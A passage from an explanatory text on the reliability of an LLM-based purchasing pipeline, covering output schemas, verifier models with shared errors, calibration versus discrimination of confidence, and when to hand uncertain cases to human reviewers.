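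A constraint on the output format can also hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose the extractor assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "unclear", 0.3 to "10" and 0.2 to "12", but the schema accepts only whole numbers. The software removes "unclear" and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The next component then receives "10", a valid quantity to which the extractor originally assigned a probability of only 0.3. The company should therefore allow "unclear" as a value and send records marked "unclear" to a person.

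Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tested whether schemas reduce errors in tool calls. An agent had to diagnose software faults by searching logs, reading files and running tests, with a limit of 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. It received the tools' rules as ordinary prose, as a schema, or as a schema with detailed error messages, and all three contained the same information. The researchers separated three kinds of error, which the purchasing system could also make:

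| Kind of error | Example in the purchasing system | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The quantity is "ten" instead of 10 | Validate the record against the schema |
| Execution | The order names a site that has closed | Look the site up in the database |
| Meaning | The order is for 12 chairs, but the email asks for 10 | Compare the order with the email |

With a schema instead of prose, the average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72, and execution failures fell from 0.54 to zero. But valid calls that were useless for the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03, making up most of the extra valid calls. Invalid and useless calls together rose from 6.3 to 6.8 per run. Adding detailed error messages to the schema left the averages unchanged, and the agent failed every task under all three conditions.

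This was a small pilot with eight tasks and one very weak model of 0.5 billion weights, so it can't show how much schemas help a capable agent. But it shows why a drop in invalid calls is poor evidence that a system works better. Liu and colleagues found a case where fixing the form was enough, because their models had often chosen the right action but written it in an old format.

Ordinary code can catch some errors of meaning if the company can write rules for them. It might reject any quantity that doesn't appear in the email, or any order above a spending limit. But if an email asks for 10 chairs and 12 desks, a record for 12 chairs will pass both tests. Rejecting a record and asking the same model again helps only if the failure was random.

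Another model can compare the record with the email, but it may share the extractor's mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark those of others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger when the judge and the other model came from the same company. Judges also marked stronger models down when those models were right and the judge was wrong. A company that uses a model as a verifier should therefore test it on mistakes made by the component it will check.

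Rabanser and colleagues list monitoring as an open problem, because a model that monitors an agent has the same kinds of weakness as the agent, while fixed rules can give firm guarantees but miss new kinds of failure. They also ask whether small checkers that engineers can verify would give useful guarantees around a larger agent, and what the system should do when a checker rejects an output.

### Handing over uncertain cases

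The company could run two extractors on each email and pass the email to a person whenever they disagree. Suppose each extractor is wrong on 5 emails in 100, and both are wrong on 2 in 100. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which was the average for models on Kim and colleagues' first leaderboard. The comparison below shows the results alongside those for independent errors, where we assume three equally likely wrong answers.

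| Per 100 emails | Partly shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, accepted | 92 | 90.3 |
| Same wrong answer, accepted | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Different answers, sent to a person | 6.8 | 9.7 |

Shared errors make the system look better because fewer emails need a person, but they also let through about 14 times as many wrong orders. In Kohli's experiment, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Unanimous agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where the models were split.

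A single component can also report its confidence, and the system can hand over cases that fall below some threshold. Whether this works depends on the model's calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

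To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group N answers by confidence. If group b has n_b answers, an average confidence c_b and a share y_b of right answers, the score is

1 − Σ (n_b/N) |y_b − c_b|.

They measure discrimination by the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

An extractor that is right on 95% of emails and reports 95% confidence for all of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to find the errors. Another extractor might report 60% whenever it is right and 50% whenever it is wrong. Its calibration score is only about 0.6, yet a threshold of 55% would catch every error.

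Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse. On GAIA, agents have therefore become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they have failed.

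This result is disappointing for handing over cases, because poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If an extractor is right on only 95% of the emails where it reports 99% confidence, the company can measure this on a labelled sample and have code replace 99% with 95%. This kind of correction doesn't change how the emails rank by confidence, so it can't improve discrimination.

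The result may not apply to the company's own models. The researchers used self-reported confidence because users of the leading commercial models usually can't see anything better. A company that hosts a finetuned extractor can read each token's probability and use, for example, the probability of the quantity as the confidence in it. The company has to test whether this gives better discrimination on its own emails, and test again after retraining.

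How much a handover helps depends mainly on how well the model's confidence separates wrong answers from right ones. Out of 1,000 emails, an extractor with 95% accuracy gets 50 wrong. Suppose a person checks the 100 with the lowest confidence and corrects 90% of the errors among them. If those 100 emails include 30 of the errors, 23 wrong orders remain. If confidence is no better than chance at picking out errors, the 100 emails include only about five, and about 45 wrong orders remain. The reviewer also misses some errors, and so is another component with a failure probability. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest adding a reviewer to their calculation for cases where the models disagree, but they haven't tested this.

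Calibration matters when the company has to decide how many emails to check. If a wrong order costs $200 and a check costs $4, and the reviewer catches every error, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2%. An overconfident extractor might assign a 1% chance of error to emails where the true chance is 5%. The company would then skip the $4 check and lose an average of $10 on each email. The threshold also has to leave the reviewer a manageable number of cases.
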